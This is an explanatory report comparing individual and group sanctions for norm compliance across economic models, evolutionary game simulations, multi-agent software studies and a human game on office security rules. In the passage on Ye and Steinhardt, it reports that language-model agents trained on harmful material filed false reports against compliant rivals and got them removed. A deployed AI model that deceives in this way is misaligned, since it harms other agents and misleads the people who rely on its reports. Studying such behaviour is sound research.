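# Individual and group sanctions for norm compliance: effects on compliance, output and agents with different attitudes to risk

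## Norms, sanctions and who bears the penalty

An individual sanction penalises only the agent who breaks a rule, while a group sanction, or collective sanction, penalises every member of a group when at least one of them breaks a rule. An agent here is anyone or anything that makes its own decisions, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. A teacher who punishes a whole class because one unknown pupil played a prank is using a group sanction. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, cite an early example from the Code of Hammurabi, under which a robbery victim who could not identify the robber could collect compensation from the city where the robbery took place.

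Economists have compared individual and group sanctions in models, experimenters in games played for money, and computer scientists in simulations with software agents, and their results conflict. Du, Narron and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Sanction under Variable Observability in a Secure, Collaborative Environment*, simulated a university laboratory and found more compliance under group sanctions than individual ones. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, ran a game with human players and found that group sanctions produced no more compliance than individual ones, and produced less once players could also punish one another. The results conflict partly because studies use terms differently and partly because designs that look alike create different incentives.

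### Norms, violations and sanctions

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a norm as one party's expectation that another will behave in a certain way. For example, Alice expects Bob to switch off the office heater when he leaves. Bob complies with the norm if he switches it off and violates it if he leaves it on. A sanction is a reaction to compliance or violation, intended mainly to promote compliance. Rewards for good conduct are therefore sanctions too, but below the word means a penalty unless the text says otherwise. If the heater burns out because Bob left it on, he suffers for his violation, but this is not a sanction because nobody did it to promote compliance.

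Nardin and colleagues found that existing classifications of sanctions used different words for the same thing and the same word for different things, and proposed six dimensions for classifying sanctions instead.

| Dimension | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the sanction should achieve | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement |
| Issuer | Whether a recognised authority stands behind it | Formal, informal |
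| Locus | Whether the agent who applies it also receives it | Self-directed, other-directed |
| Mode | Whether it affects its target at once or through what others do later | Direct, indirect |
| Polarity | Whether it is a reward or a penalty | Positive, negative |
| Discernability | Whether the target is bound to notice it | Noticeable, unnoticeable |

A fine from a regulator is formal, other-directed, direct, negative and noticeable. Gossip is informal and indirect, and the target may never learn of it. Nardin and colleagues account for gossip by separating four roles that coincide in a fine. If A warns B that C is untrustworthy, A is the source and sender of the sanction, B is the receiver, and C is the target.

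The scheme allows the target of a sanction to be an individual or a group, but it has no dimension for whether the target is the agent who broke the norm, a distinction that matters for this report.

### Why designers allow violations at all

Software can make a forbidden act impossible instead of penalising it. For example, an office network can block any computer that lacks the latest security update. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous programs or people interact, call this regimentation. Under the alternative, regulation, agents can violate the norm but may face a sanction if somebody detects the violation. Nardin and colleagues trace both terms to work by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot in 1993. Unlike incapacitation, such as a 30-day ban on signing new contracts, regimentation never lapses.

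One objection to regimentation is that it limits the agents. Intercepting their messages and blocking the forbidden ones reduces their autonomy, while controlling their internal states rules out a mixed population of agents built by different people. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) adds that a central authority, the usual operator of such controls, becomes impractical in large distributed systems.

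A more basic difficulty, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, is that an exhaustive list of what agents may and may not do is feasible only in small, controlled environments. In other environments, the right act will sometimes violate a norm. One of their examples is a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. A hard-wired limit would prevent this. Under regulation, the taxi can speed and the authority can waive the fine. Yan and colleagues build this kind of discretion into a programming language for norms. In their example program, an agent that misses a three-second deadline gets a fine unless it is in an emergency.

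Automated checks of building designs against regulations happen once, before construction, and a design that fails need never be built. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts this with a population of autonomous agents that make decisions in a building every day. Their compliance is a property of their behaviour, so it needs continuous checking. The designer of such a system may have chosen the wrong norms or penalties. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) therefore have the system learn from its records how obeying the norms relates to the results the designer wanted, and adjust the sanctions while it runs.

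This flexibility means that some agents will break the norm, so the penalties have to limit the number of violators without doing too much damage themselves. Slavkovik and colleagues write that agents ignore a norm whose sanction is too weak, while a norm with an absurdly harsh sanction, such as death for walking on the grass, disrupts the society it should serve.

### Who imposes the penalty, and who bears it

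In an example from Nardin and colleagues, three neighbours with solar panels, John, Joseph and Mary, agree to sell their power together. A broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they deliver at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month and $0.02 if they fall short. Each promises 350. Mary neglects the servicing her manufacturer recommends, her panel fails, and the price drops for everyone, so John earns $7.00 instead of $17.50 for the 350 kilowatt-hours he delivered. He and Joseph may then demand compensation from Mary or tell others that she is unreliable. The price cut, set by a contract with an outside party, penalises all three neighbours, whereas the demand for compensation and the gossip come from peers and affect only Mary.

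Who imposes a penalty and who bears it are separate questions, but much of the literature conflates them. Yan and colleagues list institutional, social and self-enforcement, all of which describe who imposes the penalty. Chapkovski quotes an earlier definition of collective sanctions that specifies both who punishes (authorities or outsiders) and who suffers (an entire group). The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence. Chapkovski cites a meta-analysis that found punishment by peers more effective than punishment by a central authority. That finding concerns who punishes, so it is not evidence on whether an authority should fine one person or a whole group.

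An authority, a single peer or a group acting together can punish the violator alone, everyone in the violator's group, or one member picked by lottery. In the First World War, the authority was the Italian army, which executed soldiers chosen by lot from companies that had broken in combat. In some early societies, a victim's relatives could retaliate against any relative of the injurer. Miceli and Segerson, who collect these cases, treat punishment by lottery as closely related to group punishment because every member runs the same risk.

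Chapkovski counts a random sanction as a collective one, treating a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as the same burden as a certain loss of 10. This equivalence holds for an agent who cares only about the average loss.

### Risk attitudes and measures of success

Many agents care about more than averages. Given a choice between losing 5 for certain and tossing a coin to lose either 10 or nothing, a risk-averse agent accepts the certain loss, a risk-seeking agent tosses the coin, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent because the average loss is 5 either way. Most penalties depend on whether somebody gets caught, so the same schedule of fines can affect these agents differently. The arithmetic below assumes risk-neutral agents.

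Compliance is the most obvious measure of a sanction's success, but studies that report average contributions could rank two sanctions differently from studies that report the share of members who comply. Suppose a norm requires each member of a group of four to give at least half of their money to a common fund. If two members give everything and two give nothing, the average gift is half of a member's money, and half the members comply. If all four give exactly half, the average is the same, but everyone complies.

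Task performance is the productive work that agents complete, measured in points, output or earnings. Security rules take time away from this work, and the penalties for breaking them may too. Du and colleagues tracked both compliance and task performance in a simulation where graduate students had to comply with security norms while staying motivated as researchers. Another measure is how quickly agents return to compliance after a violation, which some studies call resilience. It matters because a system with a few violations that each last for weeks may be worse off than one with many that each last an hour.

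### The deterrent value of a fine

The economic analysis of punishment starts from Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Only the guilty are punished in this model, as Dillbary and Miceli (2023) point out in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*. Under group sanctions, agents that comply can be punished too, so the deterrent value of a sanction should be the difference between an agent's expected penalty if it violates the norm and its expected penalty if it complies.

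A group has n members, each of whom violates the norm with probability q, independently of the others. With probability p, the enforcer checks the whole group and finds any violations. The fine is F.

Under an individual sanction a violator expects to pay pF. A complier pays nothing. The deterrent value is pF.

Under a group sanction with the same fine per head, a violator again expects to pay pF, because its own violation is enough to trigger the fine. But a complier pays as well whenever the enforcer checks and at least one of the other n − 1 members has violated. All of the others comply with probability (1 − q)^(n−1), so a complier expects to pay pF[1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)]. Subtracting this from pF leaves a deterrent value of

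pF(1 − q)^(n−1).

A member's own choice affects its bill only when everybody else has behaved. In all other cases the fine arrives anyway.

With four members, a violation rate of 0.2, a one-in-two chance of a check and a fine of 10, the chance that the other three all comply is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The results are:

| | Individual sanction | Group sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Violator's expected penalty | 5 | 5 |
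| Complier's expected penalty | 0 | 2.44 |
| Deterrent value | 5 | 2.56 |
| Expected penalty for the whole group | 4 | 11.8 |

The last row counts all four members. Under the individual sanction, there are 0.8 violators on average, each expecting to pay 5. Under the group sanction, all four pay 10 whenever the enforcer checks and finds at least one violation, which happens with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^4), or about 0.295. The group sanction therefore takes nearly three times as much money on average and produces about half the deterrence. Raising the fine to about 19.5 would restore the deterrent value to 5, but the group would then expect to pay about 23 in total.

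Deterrence weakens further in larger groups. At the same violation rate, the deterrent value falls to 0.67 with ten members and 0.07 with twenty. Chapkovski likewise concludes that in a sizeable group under collective sanctions, obeying the norm is no longer a workable way to avoid punishment.

A sanction is meant to change the violation rate, but a group sanction's deterrent effect also depends on the rate members expect. Suppose that breaking the norm is worth 3 to each member. An individual sanction with a deterrent value of 5 stops everyone. The group sanction stops a member only if that member expects the others to violate less than about 16 per cent of the time. Members who expect compliance therefore comply, while the group fine deters nobody if everyone expects bad behaviour. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the same rule and fine can keep one group at full compliance and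 leave another at none.

These numbers depend on the details of the design. If the enforcer checks each member separately instead of all at once, it misses some of the others' violations, and the deterrent value rises from 2.56 to about 3.65. If everyone loses 10 for each violation found, instead of 10 however many are found, a member's own violation always adds to its penalty. The deterrent value then returns to the full 5, but the group's expected loss rises to 16.

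### When the enforcer cannot tell who did it

Enforcers often detect a violation without knowing who committed it, a situation not considered so far. In a 1999 rape case in Michigan that Dillbary and Miceli describe, DNA evidence pointed to identical twins, but nobody could establish which of them was guilty, so both went free. Police took the opposite course at the protests during the US presidential inauguration of January 2017, when they arrested more than 200 people although only a handful had smashed windows. After acquittals and mistrials, prosecutors had dropped all the remaining charges by 2018.

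Let r be the probability that the enforcer can identify the violator once a check has revealed a violation, and suppose that nobody pays when identification fails. The individual sanction's deterrent value shrinks to prF. The group sanction keeps its value of pF(1 − q)^(n−1), because it requires only the knowledge that somebody in the group did it. For a purely self-interested agent, then, the group sanction deters more whenever

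r < (1 − q)^(n−1).

In the example, the individual fine deters more than the group fine if the enforcer can identify more than a 0.512 share of violators. If the enforcer can identify four in ten, the individual fine has a deterrent value of 2, compared with 2.56 for the group fine. If the enforcer can identify six in ten, the individual fine's value rises to 3, so the enforcer should use it. This threshold is higher when violations are rarer and the group is smaller.

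Miceli and Segerson's conclusion is much less favourable to group punishment. In their model one potential offender hides among innocent people, and under individual punishment the enforcer always fines a suspect, rightly or wrongly. If the enforcer has no evidence and picks at random from a group of n, the best individual fine is n times the best group fine, and the two policies deter equally well. In the example above, a lottery in which one of the four members pays 40 likewise has the same deterrent value (2.56) and expected total (11.8) as the group fine of 10. Individual punishment is better once it is worth paying for detection that beats the lottery, which in a group of four means picking the culprit more than one time in four.

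The difference arises because Miceli and Segerson let the fine rise to make up for poor detection, whereas the threshold of 0.512 is calculated with a fixed fine per head. Real fines have a ceiling, since people cannot pay more than they own. Dillbary and Miceli find that when such a ceiling prevents a higher fine, an enforcer keeps deterrence up by spreading the penalty over several people. The case for a group sanction is strongest when violators have little money and the evidence is weak.

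Miceli and Segerson also consider an enforcer whose only aim is to give the offender a fitting punishment after the event. If the enforcer has no evidence of who the offender is, and punishing one person at random would still do more good than harm, then punishing all n members of the group does n times as much net good, because the offender is certain to be punished. They suggest this helps explain why group punishment was so common in societies that had no police and saw punishment as revenge.

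### Three things that could add to its force

All of this assumes that members care only about their own penalty and don't try to influence each other's behavior. Nakao and Chai (2011), in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, asked why avengers punish a culprit's whole ethnic group or tribe, and proposed three mechanisms. Chapkovski adapts these to argue that a group sanction may deter more than self-interest would suggest.

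Concern for others is the simplest factor to add to the calculation. In the group of four, a member who violates the norm raises the expected fine of each of the other three by 2.56. If the violator minds a colleague's loss about a third as much as their own, the deterrent value of the group fine rises back to 5, equal to that of the individual fine. For someone who minds another's loss more than their own, as a parent might, a group punishment hurts more than an individual one. Group fines can also weaken compliance, because members who comply but are fined anyway may see little reason to keep complying.

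Group sanctions give members a financial reason to persuade or threaten each other into complying. In the example, a compliant member who talks one colleague out of a violation saves 3.2 in expected fines, whereas under an individual sanction the member would save nothing. Drawing on historical incidents and case studies, Nakao and Chai find this peer pressure the most convincing of their three mechanisms. However, everybody in the group gains when one member does the policing, so each would rather leave it to someone else.

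Members may also know who is guilty when the enforcer does not, and a threat to punish all of them may lead them to identify that person. Miceli and Segerson are sceptical because people under threat have a reason to hand over somebody, but not necessarily the right person. Without independent evidence, the result may be no better than choosing at random.

Experiments with AI agents show that sanctions based on reports can fall on compliant agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking norms and removed every agent that was reported. Half the agents in each population were bad actors, in some runs because the experimenters had trained them on unrelated harmful material such as bad medical advice. Where agents competed to market products or win chatbot users, these trained bad actors filed false reports against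 their rivals, and the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Their reports were mostly accurate in a simulated fishery, where another agent's overfishing shrank the stock that the reporter depended on and so gave it a reason to report the real culprit. A group fine gives members a similar reason to report real violators, but only if naming the wrong agent does not also lift the fine.

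## Models in which group members police one another

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modelled the peer pressure that group fines can create in *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms* (1988) and *Collective Sanctions and Compliance Norms* (1990). In his models, an outside enforcer imposes a rule that every member of a group would rather ignore. Violations harm group members only once the enforcer starts punishing the whole group for them.

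### How a group fine creates a reason to police

In an invented example, breaking a rule is worth 6 to each of four group members, so without a penalty they all break it. Suppose an enforcer now detects half of all violations and fines every member 10 for each one it detects. Each violation then costs every member, including the violator, 5 on average. A member still gains by breaking the rule, because the violation brings in 6 and costs that member 5. But if all four break it, each gains 6 and expects to lose 20. The group fine has created a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member does better by violating whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone complied.

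Members can escape the dilemma by pressing one another to comply. If pressing a colleague takes effort worth 1 and always works, the member who does it saves 5 in expected fines, for a net gain of 4. Complying leaves a member 1 worse off. A self-interested member will therefore break the rule while making others follow it, a strategy Heckathorn calls hypocritical compliance.

In his models, group members make two separate choices: whether to follow the rule, and whether to press others to comply, stay out of it, or oppose those who press. The 1988 model works out one member's decision at a time, given some tendency to violate. The 1990 model starts with everyone violating and lets members revise their choices until the group settles. Groups often reach compliance through hypocrisy, as violators press others to obey until there is enough pressure to make everyone comply. Many groups stop short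 of this and settle into a division of labour, in which some members obey and others take on the burden of making them obey.

Violating a norm while pressing others to comply (hypocrisy) benefits a group member only if fewer violations mean smaller fines. Suppose the enforcer checks the whole group at once and, if it finds any violations, fines every member 10, regardless of how many it finds. A violator has then already exposed the group to the fine and saves nothing by getting a colleague to comply. If everyone is violating, pressing one member to comply doesn't reduce anyone's fine, so policing is unlikely to start.

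### When members unite against the enforcer

Now suppose each member gains 25 by breaking the rule, and the enforcer again fines everyone 10 for each violation found. If all four break it, each gains 25 and loses 20, which is better than complying. A member still saves 5 by forcing a colleague to comply, but the colleague ends up 20 worse off. If everyone polices, everyone complies, and all are worse off than if nobody had policed. The members therefore share an interest in stopping the policing, and may use their influence to protect violators.

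| Value of a violation to the violator | Best for the individual | Best for the group | Likely use of peer pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Comply | Comply | Little need for any |
| Between 5 and 20 | Violate | Comply | To enforce the rule |
| Above 20 | Violate | Violate | To resist the rule |

In Heckathorn's models, a group can become indifferent, compliant or rebellious, depending on the strength of the sanctions, the mix of individual and collective ones, and the group's cohesion, meaning how much influence members have over one another. Cohesion can therefore help or hinder the enforcer. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives two examples of peer pressure against rules: students who support each other's drinking, and workplace norms that restrict output, which directly reduces task performance.

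Rewards can produce the same kind of opposition. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* describes simulations in which members receive incentives to contribute to a common good. The incentives range from independent, where one member's reward does not affect another's, to zero-sum, where one member's gain is another's loss. Peer norms support contributions under many conditions but work against the incentives under others. A companion paper, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, adds that the usual effects of cohesion and of failing to police may then reverse. When peers enforce a harmful norm, the common good benefits if some of them fail to enforce it. A group fine avoids direct rivalry because everyone pays together, but can still provoke opposition when compliance is burdensome.

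### Why punish people who have done nothing wrong?

An enforcer can also combine individual and group fines. Joseph Whitmeyer, in *The Compliance You Need for a Cost You Can Afford* (2002), asked which mix secures compliance at the lowest cost. In the earlier example, a violation is worth 6. If the enforcer can identify the culprit in only four out of ten violations it finds, an individual fine alone would have to exceed 30, because a violator would pay it only one time in five. If the group fine of 10 is already in place, it costs the violator 5 on average, so an additional individual fine of just over 5 is enough. Members then comply without policing one another, although three innocent people still lose 10 each whenever the enforcer finds a violation.

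In a 2003 passage quoted in the press article *Collective sanctions widely realized*, the law professor Daryl Levinson argued that an authority might punish group members because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the wrongdoers, rather than because they share the guilt. This argument does not support a group fine where members know no more than the enforcer does or have no influence over the violator.

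Members can also use their knowledge and influence to conceal violations. In the example, hiding a violation saves each member 5, just as preventing it would, and the violator keeps the gain of 6. A group fine may therefore encourage cover-ups unless the enforcer can detect violations independently.

George Fletcher, a law professor at Columbia University, objects on moral grounds in the same article. He says that even if tribes ought to help a government, it does not follow that the government may threaten them with mass destruction to make them help. Dillbary and Miceli criticise the small literature on collective liability for concentrating on the benefits, mainly monitoring and information about culprits, and mostly ignoring the drawbacks. They also note that much of this literature is informal and relies on historical examples.

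### An evolutionary model of fines and policing

Heckathorn assumes that group members weigh costs and benefits. Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015), in *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*, assume instead that agents follow fixed strategies and that strategies with higher payoffs spread. They call a group sanction "implicated punishment".

Agents meet in random groups of n to play a public goods game. Cooperators pay c into a fund and defectors pay nothing. The fund grows by a factor of m, and all members receive equal shares. An authority inspects the group with probability p and fines every member F if it finds at least one defector. Each cooperator then becomes a punisher with probability s. A punisher pays an amount a to take an amount h from each defector.

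Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. Cooperating earns more than defecting when

pFx^(n−1) + ps(n−1)[hx − a(1 − x)] > c(1 − m/n).

The right-hand side is the cost of contributing minus what the contributor gets back from the fund. The first term on the left is the deterrent value of the group fine. The second is the amount a defector expects to lose to punishers minus the amount a cooperator expects to spend on punishing.

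In one of the main examples, groups have five members, the fund triples, and a contribution of 1 costs the contributor 0.4 after the return. The authority inspects half the time and the fine is 1. Half of the cooperators punish, paying 0.3 to take 1 from each defector. For these values, the condition gives a tipping point of 51 per cent. Cooperation spreads to everyone if it starts above that share of the population and dies out if it starts below. If the authority inspects only one time in ten, cooperation always dies out.

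Most of this effect comes from peer punishment. Without it, the group fine sustains cooperation only if about 95 per cent of agents already cooperate. If inspections still trigger peer punishment but there is no group fine, the tipping point is 54 per cent, almost as low as with both. The case for the group fine in this model therefore depends on whether it is needed to trigger peer punishment.

Chen and colleagues also find that more frequent inspection helps more than a larger fine. This is because they assume that peers punish only after an inspection has found a defector, so more inspections lead to more peer punishment. Doubling the fine lowers the tipping point only from 51 to 49 per cent. Without peer punishment, doubling the fine would have the same effect as doubling the inspection rate.

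Cooperation can fail at any fine or inspection rate because universal defection is always stable. A lone cooperator among defectors pays the contribution, still suffers the group fine and may also spend money on punishing everyone else. A fully cooperative group earns 2 per member in each round, whereas a group of defectors produces nothing and loses 0.5 per member in fines. Without the fine, the defectors would break even.

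An individual fine of the same size would do better here if the authority could identify every defector. Its deterrent value of 0.5 exceeds the 0.4 cost of contributing, so cooperation would spread from any starting point even without peer punishment. The advantage holds as long as the authority identifies more than four in five of the defectors it detects. All these comparisons assume that strategies spread according to average earnings, which makes the agents effectively risk-neutral.

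### Does policing work better in larger groups?

Chen and colleagues find that groups of intermediate size do worst. In their example, the tipping point is 44 per cent in groups of four, 53 per cent in groups of six, 47 per cent in groups of ten and 37 per cent in groups of twenty. They get a similar result for a population of 50 in which agents occasionally switch strategy at random. The population spends most of its time in full cooperation when groups are small or large, and in full defection when they are of intermediate size.

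This contradicts a 2013 field study by Wu Yang and colleagues of common resource management in Wolong, a Chinese nature reserve, where groups of intermediate size did best. If reserve staff detected illegal activity in a parcel of forest, every household in the group responsible for monitoring that parcel paid the same fine. The reserve also paid households to monitor logging, according to *Transformative adaptation through nature-based solutions*. Chen and colleagues reply that the field data covered only a narrow range of group sizes.

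The model's result depends on how policing grows with group size. As a group gets larger, each contributor gets back less of their contribution, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. But each defector also faces more punishers, and this effect eventually outweighs the smaller return. The model assumes that a cooperator can watch and punish nineteen others as easily as four.

If a defector surrounded by cooperators instead expects punishment from two of them, whatever the size of the group, the tipping point rises with group size, from 51 per cent in groups of five to 74 per cent in groups of ten and 86 per cent in groups of twenty. Large groups lose their advantage, but intermediate groups do not become the best. Without policing, full cooperation under the fine is unstable in any group of six or more.

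### A collective penalty without policing

*Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examines collective penalties among organisms that cannot tell cooperators from defectors. It uses the snowdrift game, named after drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. If anyone clears the road, everyone gets a benefit b, and those who shovel share the cost c. Since b is larger than c, a driver would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck, so some cooperation survives even without a penalty.

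In the single-species model, everyone suffers the same penalty, which shrinks as more members cooperate. The penalty comes from an outside pool or from compulsory contributions, so members don't have to police one another. Full cooperation is stable when the penalty's intensity exceeds 2c/n, where c is the cost of cooperation and n is the group size. This threshold falls as groups grow because a defector then saves a smaller share of the cost. In small groups, a strong enough penalty produces full cooperation from any mixed starting point, but in large groups the outcome depends on how many members cooperate at the start.

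A collective reward has to be much stronger than the penalty. Its intensity must exceed (n − 1)c, which is 4c in a group of five, compared with 0.4c for the penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore favour punishment over reward, but they do not compare group penalties with individual ones.

They also model one species penalising another at some cost to itself. Fig trees, for example, may be unable to tell pollinating wasps from parasitic ones, and respond to the wasps' combined behaviour by aborting some figs. With one host and two partners, a sufficiently severe penalty eliminates universal defection, which no reward in the model can do. In groups of twenty, however, even severe penalties can leave partners cooperating only some of the time. These results show that a group penalty can work without peer pressure, although defection is less tempting in this game than in the public goods game.

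### Who pays for the policing?

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) explain in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that in standard analyses, punishment alone seems unable to sustain cooperation because some agents cooperate but leave the punishing to others. This is itself free riding, and the temptation to do it is called the second-order free-rider problem.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the probability that a cooperator punishes. If agents could choose whether to punish, cooperators who never did so would get higher payoffs than punishers whenever there were defectors to punish. In their example, when half the population cooperates, punishing lowers a punisher's payoff by an average of 0.3 per round, compared with a net 0.4 for contributing. Punishers would become rarer, and the tipping point would rise from 51 per cent towards 95 per cent.

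Heckathorn's *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (1989) is more optimistic. It finds that cooperation in policing is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following the rule, and that hypocrisy may help collective action to start. The disagreement comes largely from timing. In Heckathorn's model, members press others to comply before a violation happens, which can save the member who applies the pressure from a fine. In the model by Chen and colleagues, peers punish after everyone has paid, so the punisher gets nothing back in that round.

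Even pressure applied in advance can cost a member more than it saves them. In the first example, stopping a violation saves the four members 20 in total and costs the violator 6, a net gain of 14 for the group. But the member who stops it saves only 5. If pressure costs between 5 and 14, the group would benefit from it, but no self-interested member would apply it.

### Hostile punishers, mistakes and resentment

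The agents in Chen and colleagues' model can only cooperate or defect, and only cooperators punish. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows every possible strategy in a public goods game with punishment, including antisocial ones that most models leave out. Coordinated punishment of defectors can still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic agents limit its stability. In some conditions, coordinated antisocial punishment undermines cooperation altogether. This is a serious problem for the favourable result, because agents who are free to punish one another may not use punishment to enforce the norm.

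Punishers in the model also never mistake a cooperator for a defector. If they instead misjudge each colleague one time in five, sparing defectors and punishing cooperators, the tipping point in the example with groups of five rises from 51 to 65 per cent. If they are wrong half the time, it reaches 83 per cent. Mistakes therefore weaken policing considerably, but even random punishment sustains cooperation from a lower starting point than the group fine alone.

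Agents in the model also do not retaliate. Bakker, Dijkstra and Flache (2016), in *Compliant and Oppositional Control in Norm Enforcement Institutions*, cite research showing that group members often disagree about how much each should contribute and how to enforce it, and that people punished by their peers frequently retaliate. If retaliation raised the cost of punishing a defector from 0.3 to 0.9, the tipping point would rise from 51 to 64 per cent. Chen and colleagues tried higher punishment costs and found that inspection, fines and policing still helped, but a group would need to start with more cooperators.

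Resentment may also depend on whether members agreed to the penalty. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* reports more cooperation under collective punishment than under individual punishment or none, but attributes this to the collective penalty combined with members' commitment to it. In Heckathorn's and Chen and colleagues' models, an outside authority imposes the fine, so members have no choice about it.

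## Office workers and security rules: two simulations and a game with people

Researchers at North Carolina State University compared individual and group sanctions, first with simulated workers and then in a game with people. In both cases the norms were everyday computer security rules, such as installing updates, and obeying them took time away from other work. The researchers concluded that group sanctions worked better in the simulations but individual sanctions worked better in the game. The game's evidence is much stronger on lost output than on compliance.

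### Simulated students in a research laboratory

CARLOS is the simulated university laboratory from the first section, where students balance security norms against research. ENGMAS, also from 2015, has the same setting. A sanctioner watches for violations and penalises either the violator or the whole group.

The researchers also varied observability, meaning how well the sanctioner can see what the agents do. In the project report *Understanding Effects of Norms and Policies on the Robustness, Liveness, and Resilience of Systems*, Berglund, Doyle and Singh (2015) gave the example of how long the sanctioner takes to discover a violation.

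Du and colleagues used CARLOS to test whether agents would be more motivated to finish research tasks if the sanctioner discovered violations late rather than at once. They also tested whether agents would comply more if the sanctioner penalised the group rather than the individual. They expected both effects, but the results supported only the second. Group sanctions also achieved compliance at a lower cost.

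Du, Narron and colleagues (2015) reported similar results in *ENGMAS*. Group sanctions gave agents more reason to comply than individual sanctions did, and cost less. When observability was low, agents tended to ignore the security rules and eventually had to leave the laboratory.

Disciplining a whole laboratory at once may save the enforcer effort but interrupt everybody's research. CARLOS tracked motivation, but the hypothesis about motivation compared late with early discovery, not group with individual sanctions. The case for group sanctions here therefore rests on compliance and the effort of enforcement rather than on output.

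Departures can also distort measured compliance. If the agents that break the rules are the ones that leave, average compliance rises even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

### How a penalty changes a simulated worker

A later paper from the same research group, *Toward effective adoption of secure software development practices* (Al-Amin, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2018), describes similar agents in more detail. It simulates 100 software developers who have to write code and test it with security tools. Two of its rules come from the CARLOS paper: an agent's preference for an action is its probability of choosing that action, and an agent that leaves never returns.

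Each simulation ran through ten projects, each lasting 60 time steps and containing 500 tasks, or five per developer. Coding a task took about six steps and testing it about five, so five tasks took about 55 of the 60 steps and left little time for learning or fixing bugs. A developer chose its next action by multiplying its preference for each available action by the reward it expected from that action, then taking the one with the highest result.

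At the deadline, a manager judged the work. Under individual sanctions, the manager penalised each developer whose own code fell short of the standard. Under group sanctions, the manager penalised everyone if the overall product fell short. A penalty for poor security raised a developer's preference for testing and for learning to test. Falling short also lowered a developer's "health", and a developer whose health dropped too far had to leave.

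This model assumes that a developer penalised for a colleague's bad code becomes keener on testing, just as the colleague does. Nobody resents the penalty or decides that being careful is pointless because the penalty comes anyway. If the agents in CARLOS reacted in the same way, group sanctions had an advantage from the start, because each penalty made the whole group more inclined to comply.

Even with this assumption, penalties for poor security mostly did not increase testing. The table gives the percentage of tasks that developers tested and found free of bugs, as a range over 50 simulations.

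| Developers' initial preference | No sanction | Individual sanction for security | Group sanction for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8–12.2 | 8.0–10.9 | 8.5–12.0 |
| Coding | 1.0–1.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Testing | 9.8–12.7 | 8.5–11.1 | 6.2–12.2 |

Individual sanctions reduced testing in at least 94 per cent of simulations for every type of developer. Group sanctions reduced it in every simulation for developers who preferred coding, but in only a little over half for the other two types. Al-Amin and colleagues attribute the reductions to repeated penalties driving developers out.

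The penalties also fell on the wrong developers. Finished code received a security score even if it was untested, and testing raised that score, so a developer could do well by writing a lot of untested code. A manager who penalised low security scores in this model was therefore largely penalising slow coding. Al-Amin and colleagues ran some simulations with developers whose habits never changed. Those who did all their coding first finished the code for 93 per cent of their tasks, tested 1.4 per cent and received the fewest sanctions. Those who tested each piece of code straight away tested 19 per cent and received more sanctions.

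In a later report on the same project, Berglund, Doyle and Singh (2017) described preliminary results from this work as favouring group sanctions for security. The final results are mixed, so the advantage of group sanctions was not clearly established even among simulated workers.

### From the simulated laboratory to a game

By 2016 the researchers were also turning the laboratory scenario into a game to find out how people react to different sanctions (Berglund, Doyle and Singh, 2016). Goyal, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) published the first results in *Applying Norms and Sanctions to Promote Cybersecurity Hygiene*. Ajmeri, Goyal and Singh (2020) added an analysis of risk attitudes in *Norms and Sanctions as a Basis for Promoting Cybersecurity Practices*. Both papers report 30 participants and 107 games, apparently from a single experiment, so the 2020 results are not an independent replication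 of the 2019 results.

Players act as office workers with computers to protect. They work on blue, red and yellow tasks, grouped into projects of one, two or three, and score points for a project only after finishing every task in it. The game lasts 40 rounds, and each task takes one round.

1. An attack may come at the start of a round, with probability 0.35. A blue, red or yellow attack removes every player's immunity of that colour, which stands for a protection such as an up-to-date patch. A black attack, a third as likely as each of the others, removes all three.
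2. A player restores a lost immunity by completing a security task, which earns no points. The norm is to do so within three rounds.
3. If another attack hits the same colour first, the player cannot do work tasks of that colour until the immunity is back.
4. An automated manager checks the players with some probability at the start of each round. If a player has missed a deadline, the manager imposes a penalty of two skipped rounds for each unfinished security task, after which the lost immunity returns. In an individual-sanction game only the late player skips rounds, whereas in a group-sanction game everyone does.
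5. In both kinds of game, a player can also spend a round on a peer sanction, which costs another player a round.

Ajmeri and colleagues recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each player answered a questionnaire about risk, watched a five-minute video and played two practice games. The players then played four games in groups of two to five. Two games used individual sanctions and two used group sanctions, in arbitrary order. Players received a fixed payment and a bonus that depended on their score.

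### The incentive to repair a computer

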